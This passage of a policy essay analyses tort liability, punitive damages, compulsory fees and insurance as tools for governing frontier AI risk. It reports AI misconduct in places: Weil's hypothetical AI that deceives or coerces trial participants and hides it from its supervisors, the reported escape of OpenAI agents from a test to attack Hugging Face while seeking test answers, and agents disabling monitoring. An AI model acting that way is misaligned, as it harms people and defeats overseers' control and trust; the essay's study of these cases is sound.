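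|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced programme if courts treated that as reasonable care, because it would spend $50 million and owe nothing. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, which is best for society, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected payment of $50 million, so it would return to the basic programme and accept the risk of bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan is right that negligence gives such a company an extra reason to take care, but in this case a lenient standard of care would produce more safety than a demanding one.

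The argument also assumes that courts can tell what reasonable care is. Weil doubts that they can for a technology that nobody yet knows how to make reliable. A negligence standard might require only well-established practices, whereas strict liability rewards a developer for finding better ones. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI with blasting dynamite and keeping a tiger. Courts apply strict liability to those activities because they consider them abnormally dangerous, but they rarely add new activities to that category.

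In a 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil argues that negligence law can address how carefully a company builds a model, but not its decision to build it. Ramakrishnan disagrees. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use, and a court could apply the same reasoning to a model. Ramakrishnan searched for cases in which an AI developer had argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour, and found none. The developers had all argued that they took reasonable precautions.

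Under negligence, a claimant who shows that a developer skipped a safety test, for example, must also show that the test would have prevented the harm, perhaps by leading the developer to delay the release. This can be very hard to prove about a system whose inner workings nobody fully understands. American courts have relaxed such requirements before, letting women injured by the drug DES sue without identifying which of its many manufacturers had made the pills their mothers took. But a developer cannot know whether a court will do the same for AI.

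Both negligence and strict liability can discourage a company from investigating its own products, because the results may help a claimant. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could make this worse for models with public weights. A developer that serves its model through an API has logs that may link the model to a cyberattack. If it publishes the weights, victims may never learn which model the attacker used. Strict liability lacks a deterrent to publishing that negligence provides, which is the risk that a jury might regard the publication itself as careless.

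Ramakrishnan and Weil also disagree about how to treat the benefits of AI that developers cannot charge for, such as faster medical research. Ramakrishnan fears that developers would hold back useful models if strict liability made them pay for harm to strangers without rewarding them for these benefits. Weil would subsidise the benefits directly and still charge developers for the harm. Strict liability seems the better rule for damage a developer can pay for, especially while nobody knows which precautions work. Neither rule gives a developer enough reason to be careful about damage that would bankrupt it several times over.

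### Putting all the liability on the developer

Fault-based rules often divide a loss among several companies. Suppose a court would assign 30% of a $1 trillion catastrophe to a developer and the rest to a cloud company and a business that used the model. If the developer is worth $500 billion, it has $300 billion at stake and will not run the $3 billion programme. Channelling all liability to the developer would put its whole $500 billion at stake, and it would then run the programme. This is part of the case for strict and exclusive developer liability, which Trout supports because he thinks developers can usually prevent accidents most cheaply.

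But channelling would free the cloud company from liability even if it had ignored clear signs of an attack on its own servers. Victims also couldn't claim against the cloud company's assets, so if a catastrophe caused more damage than the developer could pay for, they might recover less than they would if each company had to pay its share.

### Weil's punitive damages

A developer cannot pay after the worst catastrophes. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) therefore proposes that courts make developers pay punitive damages, on top of compensation, after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Weil also suggests putting part of the money into an AI safety fund.

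*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) describes an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and cannot find enough volunteers honestly. It deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from the humans and the weaker AI system that supervise it. The drug harms 100 participants, causing $100,000 of damage to each. The system has clearly acted against its operators' wishes, and a similar system with more ambitious goals might have done far more harm.

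Suppose the jury decides that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The punitive damages for each claimant are then:

chance of catastrophe × average damage ÷ number of claimants

That is 0.002 × $1 trillion ÷ 100, or $20 million each and $2 billion in total. Compensation adds only $10 million.

The example leaves out how often such near misses happen. If a system has only a one in ten chance of causing a near miss that reaches court, the expected award is $200 million, a tenth of the risk. To make the developer pay for the whole risk, the court would have to divide the $2 billion award by that one in ten chance and award $20 billion.

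The proposal would apply the same correction to the developer with $200 billion at stake, which would escape $800 billion of the $1 trillion loss through bankruptcy. If near misses are ten times as likely as catastrophes, and the $3 billion safety programme reduces both risks in the same proportion, an award of $80 billion after each near miss would make up the difference. Running the programme would then cut the developer's expected awards from $8 billion a year to $1.6 billion, saving it $6.4 billion. Together with the $1.6 billion it already saves, its gain would be $8 billion, the same as society's.

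An $80 billion award would be far larger than any punitive award that American courts have let stand. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which few claimants could prove. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive awards more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and the ratio in Weil's example is about 200 to 1. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) gives Weil some support. The Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages in that case, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm, but the defendant had also acted in bad faith. Weil accepts that these are serious obstacles and thinks state courts or legislatures could change the rules.

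The awards could also lead developers to prevent near misses rather than catastrophes. A developer might spend $500 million on filtering out embarrassing failures and cut the chance of a near miss from 10% a year to 2%, without changing the chance of catastrophe. It would save $6.4 billion in expected awards, and society would lose some of the warnings that near misses provide. Weil acknowledges that the proposal works badly if precautions against small harms do not also reduce the large risk, or if developers think a catastrophe would come without warning. He does not think either is likely, but gives little evidence. A system that can deceive its supervisors might well avoid small, visible failures.

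### Trout's objections and his alternative

Trout (2024, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*) shares the worry about the Constitution and adds that related smaller harms may be hard to find. He also expects courts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe to be erratic. A developer that cannot predict the damages might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research. Trout wrote the paper as an independent researcher, before he joined the AIUC.

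Weil answers that every policy to reduce AI risk rests on some estimate of its size, even if unstated. A jury at least knows how a particular system failed, while a regulator has to estimate the risk in advance. This is fair, but the developer also has to guess, because it must set its safety budget years before a jury hears any evidence.

Trout would have developers pay the government a compulsory fee for every large training run, before any harm occurs, and the government would cover the losses that no private insurer could. If the developer in the example did one such run a year, a fee equal to the expected damage would be $10 billion without the safety programme and $2 billion with it. The developer would therefore run the programme even if it stood to lose little in a lawsuit.

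Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the risks in a regular survey. To encourage honesty, the government would reward answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted, a method meant to make honest answers earn more. Because developers would still gain by understating their own risk, Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. The government would use some of the fees to match developers' contributions to safety research.

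Trout criticises the old nuclear indemnity fees because they depended on a reactor's power output, which gave operators no reason to take other precautions. His own fee could have the same weakness, because he recommends basing it on the computing used for training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Unless the experts also judged each developer's safeguards, a careful company and a careless one would pay the same fee for the same adjusted amount of computing.

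### Should tort law lead or fill gaps?

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, argue that tort law should fill the gap until proper regulation arrives and support it afterwards. Besides the limit on what a company can pay, they point out that a person whose bank password a criminal steals may never learn that AI was involved. Tort law also develops slowly, because cases take years and most end in settlements that set no precedent. And the threat of a lawsuit has least effect on a company that wrongly believes its model is safe, which may be the company most eager to release it.

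Weil replied that liability should be the centrepiece of AI governance because it makes developers pay for the risks they impose on others. He argued that regulators know less about the technology than developers do, and that most clearly worthwhile rules would require precautions a liable company would take anyway. He wants legislatures to establish strict liability and punitive damages in advance instead of waiting for courts to do so. He would also require insurance, so that someone other than an overconfident developer has to judge the risk.

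He also opposes copying the Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers and their insurers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

Most of Weil's version of tort law does not exist yet and would need new statutes or major changes by the courts. This weakens the strongest practical argument for tort law, which is that it already exists, while Congress may take years to regulate. A legislature willing to pass those statutes might also be willing to pass safety rules. Weil concedes other limits. Developers could still move to the more lenient country unless a treaty had the United States and China enforce each other's tort judgments. Victims also could not sue one developer for publishing a model that led its rivals to hurry and cause an accident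 of their own.

Ramakrishnan has become more sceptical about relying on liability. In September 2024 he thought detailed regulation might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he considered advance regulation urgently necessary, in part because liability can make a company more reckless after an accident. A developer that expects a ruinous court judgment has little more to lose by taking risks, and its best chance of survival may be to release a more powerful model quickly and hope to earn enough to pay.

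He suggests several changes for legislatures to consider. A developer that failed to discover and disclose a harm could owe extra damages. So could one that had not hired credible independent investigators, and its directors could also be personally liable after a catastrophe. Personal liability would add little to the money available for victims, but it would affect the people who decide what the company spends. A director may be more careful with $50 million of their own money than with $200 billion of other people's.

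### American law and the proposed shields

Ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to American AI developers today, according to Ramakrishnan. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product and therefore subject to product liability law. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claims over her son's suicide proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbot he had used. The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four related ones. Other families have sued OpenAI over suicides and a killing. These cases will help define reasonable care, but each concerns one victim or a few.

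California has also made some lawsuits easier. Its Assembly Bill 316, now law, prevents developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the system acted on its own. Another new California law lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. The AI LEAD Act, proposed in Congress, would create a federal right to sue developers for product liability.

Other proposals would protect developers. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Its supporters argued that fifty sets of liability rules would burden small developers. Weil (2025) argued in *The Case for AI Liability* that the moratorium would remove accountability and put nothing in its place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers from civil claims when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use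 AI that makes an error, if the developer had published certain documents about the model.

In 2026, Illinois legislators considered Senate Bill 3444, which would have shielded frontier developers from liability for catastrophes such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. OpenAI supported the bill. Under a rule like this, the developer in the example could publish a report for perhaps $5 million, and liability would then give it almost no reason to spend $3 billion.

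Van der Merwe and colleagues consider a broad, unconditional liability shield a bad idea for frontier AI. An example of such a shield is Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. They are also wary of shields that depend on meeting real safety standards, because a developer would have little reason to do more than the standard required.

The best argument for shielding developers from liability is that it might otherwise stop useful products. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that tort claims could halt the software industry's growth, and notes that Covid vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone masts received some protection from liability. But governments usually asked for something in return. The United States set up a compensation programme for people injured by Covid vaccines, and launch companies must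 insure against claims by the public.

Anthropic opposes shielding AI developers from liability. The company's head of federal affairs said that its draft federal AI bill, which leaked in October 2026, would have overridden some state laws but left state tort law alone. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. In November the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI regulation should not weaken existing tort liability, and that complying with the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. He also rejected the view that liability alone is enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees with it.

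Amodei wants AI companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. This is negligence law, without strict liability or channelling, so a developer that shared the blame for a catastrophe with a criminal and a careless customer would owe only part of the damage.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues imagined researchers prompting a model to write a computer worm, which then escaped the test environment and damaged computers around the world. A real containment failure, which did much less damage, occurred in July 2026. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking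 for the test's answers. The agents gained access to five customers' datasets. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also confirmed that their models entered outside companies' systems during tests in 2026.

Hugging Face might find it hard to win damages. Product liability law normally covers products that are sold or distributed, and these were experimental models in an internal test. Negligence law covers internal tests, but it limits claims for purely economic loss. Those limits defeated many claims after the Baltimore bridge collapse and may also rule out recovering the cost of investigating a break-in. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that a company could not sue over unwanted electronic messages that did not damage its computers or disrupt their operation. The federal law against hacking allows some civil claims, but only for intentional intrusion, and OpenAI's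 staff apparently did not intend one.

If the agents had destroyed equipment or shut down a hospital and injured its patients, an ordinary negligence claim would have been much stronger. Ramakrishnan proposes to close this gap by requiring developers to take care that their agents do not do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from the agent's behaviour alone. OpenAI could then argue to the jury that its containment had been reasonable, but California law would already prevent it from blaming the agents' autonomy.

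### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not face the same obstacles. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and asked the court to end a public nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In the complaint, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled out one company over a problem that every major laboratory had identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

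The state is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the maximum penalty would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement that reached a consumer. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 a violation.

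Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. An order to change practices could affect safety spending more than the penalties, because OpenAI would have to obey it whatever the expected cost of an accident. Public nuisance claims can also be expensive, and in 2019 three companies paid $305 million to settle one in California over lead paint in homes. But Bonta would have to persuade a court that a company's internal testing interferes with a right the public shares, which is a new use of the doctrine.

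The intrusion is the kind of near miss for which Weil would award punitive damages. Suppose Hugging Face proved $5 million of damage and a jury found that the tests had carried a 0.1% chance of a $500 billion catastrophe. Weil's calculation would add $500 million in punitive damages. Under current California law, Hugging Face would first have to prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety, so evidence that OpenAI had ignored earlier escapes would help prove it. Even then, an appeals court would probably overturn or reduce an award 100 times the compensation.

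The lawsuit also illustrates Ramakrishnan's concern about disclosure. According to the complaint, OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of the incidents. Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports that agents inside the company could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may decide to publish less. Extra damages for concealed incidents would give them a reason to keep publishing, but only if investigators with the power to demand records were likely to find what a company had left out.

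## Whether insurers make the firms they cover safer

An insurer can ask to see a developer's safety records before any accident, and can refuse to sell a policy without them. It has a reason to check them because it will pay part of the cost if something goes wrong. But the developer has less reason to be careful once the insurer shares that cost.

Suppose an uninsured industry does $100 million of damage a year. Its firms then buy insurance and take less care, which alone would raise the damage to $130 million. If the insurers' inspections and conditions prevent $50 million of damage, the total falls to $80 million, and the net regulatory effect is $20 million a year. If they prevent only $10 million, the total rises to $120 million. The insurers would still have prevented some accidents, but the public would be safer if the firms had no insurance.

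### What insurers can do

Price is the most familiar tool insurers have for making firms safer. If an insurer charges a careless factory $10 million a year and a careful one $7 million, the careless factory gains from any improvement that earns the discount and costs less than $3 million a year. For this to work, the insurer must be able to tell the two factories apart, and it cannot afford a discount larger than the claims it expects the improvement to prevent.

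This last limit matters for frontier AI because Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover one company for at most about $20 billion. The $3 billion safety programme in the previous section would cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.2%. Expected claims on a $20 billion policy would fall from $200 million a year to $40 million, so an insurer that priced the risk perfectly could lower the premium by only about $160 million a year, which would rarely decide whether a developer spent $3 billion.

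A retention gives the policyholder a stake in avoiding small losses. A haulage company that pays the first $1 million of each claim has a reason to prevent ordinary crashes, but it loses no more from a crash that costs $50 million than from one that costs $1 million.

Insurers also inspect and monitor their customers. The economists Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied an American car insurer that offered new customers a possible discount if they let a device record their driving for a few months. The drivers who accepted were already safer than average, and they became about 30% safer while the device was recording. Monitoring can change behaviour, though a driver or an AI developer may behave differently after it ends.

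An insurer can refuse to cover firms that don't take a precaution, instead of offering a discount to those that do. This can achieve more, because a firm that cannot operate without insurance has to take the precaution whatever it costs. An insurer could in principle demand the whole $3 billion programme, but this would save it only about $160 million in expected claims, and it would lose the customer if a competitor demanded less.

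After an accident, the insurer can refuse to pay if the policyholder broke the policy's terms. That threat may lead firms to follow the terms, but if the insurer does refuse and the firm is bankrupt, victims get nothing. The tanker conventions therefore let insurers refuse victims only in narrow cases.

Insurers sometimes pay for research that no single policyholder would fund. American car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and it now rates cars on features that buyers cannot easily judge. One of its researchers, Matthew Brumbelow, found that cars with good headlight ratings had about a fifth fewer single-vehicle crashes at night than cars with poor ratings. Car insurers also lobbied for the law requiring airbags.

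Trout, Dattani and Kvist say in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that this work by insurers contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Dattani and Kvist founded the AIUC, and Trout was advising the company when they wrote the article. Insurers probably contributed, but so did federal safety standards, seat-belt laws, better roads and campaigns against drink-driving, and nobody has separated out the insurers' share.

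### Private regulation or damage control

The modern case for insurers as regulators comes from the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), they argue that private insurers are better than government at collecting some of the information that safety rules require. Where insurers have this advantage, the law could make firms either fully liable or not liable at all, and leave the details of safety to insurers. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they add that government regulators are not paid for performance, whereas an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money.

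Ben-Shahar and Logue give housing as one example. Most buyers cannot tell whether a house would survive a hurricane or an earthquake, and the American federal government largely leaves building standards to states and towns. Insurers rate local building codes and press towns to enforce stricter ones. Sharkey (2012), in *Insurance as Safety Regulator*, admired their article but noted that some of its claims "still await empirical testing".

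Ten years later, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued that insurers mainly limit moral hazard, the carelessness that insurance itself causes. A retention, for example, is the part of a loss that the firm has not insured, so it cannot make the firm more careful than it would be with no insurance. Trout replies that even small charges can change behaviour considerably. That may reduce moral hazard, but it does not answer the main objection.

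The objection also applies to discounts. A developer that could have paid $20 billion itself already had a reason to prevent that part of the loss. The policy removes that reason, and the $160 million discount restores it. An accurately priced policy makes a firm safer than it would be without insurance only if the firm could not have paid for the loss itself, or if the insurer does more than set a price.

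Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that competition weakens insurers' incentive to make their customers safer. Suppose a $10 million research project would prevent $30 million of claims across an industry. An insurer with a fifth of the market would save only $6 million, so it would not pay for the project, whereas one that covered the whole industry would. A competitor can also wait until an insurer has made its customers safer and then win them over with a lower price.

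Car insurers overcame this problem by sharing the cost of their institute, and Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can reduce losses. The two sides disagree about how often insurers do so, which is a narrower dispute than their papers' titles suggest.

### Trout's framework

Trout tries to predict when insurers will make the firms they cover safer. Insurers can improve matters only if firms would take too little care without insurance, so Trout first looks for reasons why they might. Firms may be judgment-proof or expect a government bailout. Competitors may copy their safety research, or share the damage to the industry's reputation when one firm causes an accident. Managers may be overconfident about events they have never experienced, or expect to have left before one occurs.

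Customers already discipline firms for some accidents. A company whose power tools injure buyers will lose sales, so liability and insurance have less to add. But people who live near a chemical plant may never buy anything from it, so they may have no way to discipline it as customers. Trout therefore expects insurers to help most with rare accidents that do more than about $100 million of damage to outsiders.

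The next question in the framework is whether insurers will make the effort. They put more work into a few large policies than into thousands of small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention. Specialised insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals such as those in shipping and nuclear power do best. Insurers do badly when damage appears decades after its cause, as with asbestos, or when technology and criminals' methods change quickly.

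Under this framework, even full insurance for liabilities of up to $20 billion would change little for Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which are large enough to absorb such a loss themselves. This result surprised Trout, whose earlier papers had treated judgment-proofness as the frontier AI industry's main problem. Some start-ups could not have paid that much when Trout was writing in 2025, but the leading ones have since become far more valuable, which strengthens the conclusion.

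Trout thinks the race for market share does more harm, because a developer gains no customers by preventing a rare catastrophe. Much safety research also helps competitors as soon as it is public. Trout cites a survey in which about 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to get higher priority. He also cites reports that companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on how to control superhuman AI. This is evidence of a problem, but it does not show how much developers underspend on safety.

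Trout acknowledges that if insurers only charged accurate premiums, developers racing each other would still face the same choice between safety and speed. But an insurer does not care which developer wins. If it covered all of them, it could demand the same minimum precautions from each, and none would fall behind by complying. Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which developers would have to use.

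An insurer that covered every developer could have the opposite incentive under negligence law. Courts often judge care by what is normal in an industry, so a new precaution that one developer adopts can make the others look careless. The insurer might therefore save money by keeping normal practice undemanding. Trout recognises this problem, which makes the proposal depend heavily on strict liability. Without any liability there would be little to insure, as Weil and Arnold (2025) pointed out in their response to a Californian working group's draft report on frontier AI.

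Trout is optimistic that insurers can price a catastrophe they have hardly seen. Researchers who worked backwards from American nuclear premiums in 1981 found an implied rate of one serious accident every 400 reactor-years (years of operation by one reactor). A government study in 1975 had estimated one every 20,000. Later experience was much closer to the insurers' figure. But insurers add a margin for profit and uncertainty, so the high premiums may have reflected caution rather than an accurate estimate of the risk.

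### Fuel tanks, oil wells and cars

American petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which can leak into drinking water. Federal rules require most owners to show that they can pay for a clean-up, and many states helped by setting up public funds that charged careful and careless owners alike. Michigan's fund ran short of money and stopped taking new claims in 1995. Owners then had to find private insurance, which cost more for old or poorly protected tanks.

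In a 2011 study, Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White used 14 years of records on individual stations to compare Michigan with places where public cover continued. They found that Michigan's switch away from public cover had reduced leaks by more than 20%, mainly because owners closed or replaced risky tanks before they failed. Over eight years, the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks and saved over $400 million.

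This is good evidence for risk-based premiums, but because it compares private insurance with flat-priced public insurance, it does not show what owners would have done with no insurance. In a second article that year, Yin, Alexander Pfaff and Kunreuther used an economic model to address that question. A small station can escape a fine by going bankrupt, and officials cannot afford to check every tank. Compulsory insurance can solve both problems, provided that insurers inspect the tanks and set premiums according to what they find.

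Trout counts storage tanks among the catastrophic risks for which insurance works. Yet the savings in Michigan come to roughly $130,000 a leak, which could ruin a petrol station but is far below Trout's own threshold of $100 million. Insurers also had thousands of leaks to learn from.

Texas provides a comparison closer to a world without insurance. In the early 2000s the state began requiring oil and gas producers to buy bonds, under which another company guarantees to pay if the producer fails to clean up. Judson Boomhower reported in 2019 that about 6% of producers left the market at once, most of them small and many with poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 4% on average, and pollution fell sharply. The largest fifth did not change their production. They could already pay for their own damage, and frontier developers resemble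 them in that respect.

Compulsory car insurance seems to have increased road deaths in the United States. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied deaths in every state from 1970 to 1998, and used the fact that states began requiring insurance at different times to separate its effect from other changes. Deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage point fall in the share of uninsured drivers. Car insurers raise premiums after accidents, but evidently this did not offset the drop in care among newly insured drivers.

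Cohen and Dehejia also estimated that no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability to one another, increased traffic deaths by about 6%. Trout notes that the overall body of research on no-fault laws has not established that they cause more accidents. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that an insurance requirement improves safety regardless of what insurers do.

### Why cyber insurers did not raise security

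In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen. Lawsuits followed, and insurers began to cover them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a study which found that by 2015 the average company with a breach was spending $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people. At a meeting in 2012, the Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to help the cyber insurance market grow, because officials believed insurers would discover which defences worked and reward companies that used them.

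Cyber insurers could not measure how often attacks happened. Companies did not have to report most attacks other than thefts of personal data, and few did so voluntarily. Attackers also changed their methods in response to new defences, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. Insurers failed to predict the 2019–2020 surge in ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They then doubled or tripled many premiums.

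Insurers also could not measure how well a particular company protected itself, and most relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, and still have old accounts without it. Most insurers therefore based their prices on revenue and industry. Two hospitals of the same size might pay the same premium even if one spent $2 million a year more on security.

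Earlier research supports this account. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues at the research organisation RAND examined more than 100 cyber policies that insurers had filed with state regulators. To set prices, insurers commonly started with a company's size, then adjusted for its industry and security. Some admitted that they had little data and had borrowed prices from competitors or other kinds of insurance.

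Cyber insurers could have learned more by sending engineers to test each customer's network. But *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how customers and brokers pressed insurers to keep checks light, and how an insurer that asked for more risked losing business. Insurers could also make money without knowing which customers were careful. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, claims and related costs came to only 32.4% of premiums, according to figures that Trout collected. Trout takes this as a sign that insurers priced cyber risk well overall, although they also excluded many of the largest losses.

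Lawyers made it even harder to learn from attacks. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to attacks. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and restricted who could see the findings, to keep claimants from using this material in court. This may have reduced the damages insurers paid, but it left companies and their insurers knowing less about how to prevent future attacks.

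Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to have all the same problems as cyber insurance, because companies have few reasons to report AI failures, experts disagree about which safeguards work, and a developer's systems are harder to assess than an ordinary office network. Their evidence covers how cyber insurers behaved but does not compare attacks on insured companies with attacks on similar uninsured ones, so it cannot show that insurance had no effect on security.

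Trout answers that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and get information from the cloud companies that host them. They also broadly agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and software that watches each computer for signs of attack. An article in Tech Policy Press also credits insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. These gains came slowly. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* estimates that the market took about 20 years to mature, and says that even then it had not built the systems needed to verify customers' claims about their security.

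Trout also argues that AI is easier to test than a reactor, because an insurer can pay experts to attack a model and see what it does, and that even crude premiums could slow a reckless race, because they rise as a company grows. Premiums probably could slow the race, but a premium based on revenue would slow the most careful developer as much as the least careful one.

Trout wants developers to disclose more and to be liable without proof of fault, so that insurers invest in safety instead of lawyers. The model is workers' compensation, which made American employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of who was at fault. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, and Trout gives insurers' inspectors much of the credit. But the results varied by industry. The economic historian Price Fishback found that fatal accidents in coal mines rose after states introduced workers' compensation. Miners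 worked far apart underground, where supervisors could not easily watch them.

Although Abraham is sceptical of private regulation, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that AI insurance will grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance now brings in $16.6 billion a year in the United States, but its history shows that an insurance market can grow that large while doing little to make its customers safer.

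### Kidnap insurance

Companies that send staff to dangerous places can insure against kidnapping. A 1979 convention requires member states to prosecute or extradite hostage-takers, but no treaty sets rules for negotiating a ransom. In *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2017), the political economist Anja Shortland describes how insurers at Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers share risks, created such rules.

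In kidnap insurance, the moral hazard affects the criminals. If kidnappers know that an insurer will pay, they have a reason to take more hostages and demand more money. A generous ransom also raises the price of the next hostage, who may be another insurer's customer.

The insurers' rules are meant to prevent this. A customer must keep the policy secret. If someone is taken, the family or employer has to raise the ransom and claim it back later, so the money really is scarce during the negotiation. The insurer pays for an experienced adviser, who usually recommends a low first offer followed by smaller and smaller increases. Insurers share information about past ransoms, and because a few of them dominate the business, they can pressure one that overpays. They also advise customers on how to avoid being kidnapped.

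Shortland reports that well over 90% of insured hostages come home alive. Insurance may not fully explain this, because insured victims often work for companies with good security, and their kidnappers usually want money rather than publicity. The survival rate also doesn't measure how many kidnappings happened because insurance existed. Trout mentions anecdotal evidence that kidnappings fell in places that banned kidnap insurance.

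The rules are weaker when someone outside the system will pay more. Shipowners lost money every day that Somali pirates held their vessels, and many settled quickly. The average ransom rose from a few hundred thousand dollars in the mid-2000s to about $5 million in 2011. European governments also paid ransoms to terrorists. In 2014 the New York Times estimated that al-Qaeda and its affiliates had collected at least $125 million in ransoms over six years, mostly from governments.

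Still, a small group of insurers in London persuaded customers in dozens of countries to follow the same procedures. The customers agreed because they wanted the cover and the expert help that came with it. AI developers might accept common safety conditions too, but only if they valued the insurance as much.

### What frontier AI shares with these cases

| | Fuel tanks | Cars | Cyber | Kidnap | Frontier AI |
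|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the insurer check precautions? | Easily | Partly, with a recording device | Poorly at first, better now | Partly | Only with the developer's help |
| Past claims to learn from | Thousands | Millions | Many, but companies hid the details | Private, but insurers share them | Almost none for catastrophes |
| Do criminals cause the harm? | No | Rarely | Usually | Always | Sometimes |
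| Number of insurers | Several | Many | Many | Few | Not yet settled |
| Evidence on harm | Fewer leaks than under public funds | More deaths | No clear improvement in security | Most hostages survive; effect on kidnappings unknown | None yet |

AI insurance looks most like cyber insurance in the risks it would cover. In both fields, the technology changes quickly, attackers adapt, companies have reasons to hide their failures, and many customers depend on the same few systems. An AI insurer would have no equivalent of a tank's age, which is easy to check and predicts accidents well. The most worrying models may not be on sale. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test, which no scan from outside the company running it would have revealed beforehand.

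The small number of developers makes close monitoring more practical. A cyber insurer that charges a company $20,000 a year cannot afford to send engineers for a month. An insurer that collected $200 million a year from a frontier developer could spend a tenth of that on a permanent team inside the company. It would also have a much stronger reason to find out whether the safeguards worked, because it could lose so much on one policy.

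But an insurer with very few customers also depends more on each of them. If it covered six developers that paid similar premiums, turning one away would cost it about a sixth of its income. A cyber insurer with thousands of customers can refuse the worst of them and lose little income.

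## How much AI risk the insurance market can carry

OpenAI has bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites. Shipowners' clubs arrange more than ten times as much for a single ship, and Trout thinks commercial insurers could cover one company for up to about $20 billion. Insurers offer AI developers so little partly because catastrophic AI risk lacks most of the features that make a risk easy to insure. Keeping billions of dollars ready for an event that may never happen is also expensive.

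### What makes a risk insurable

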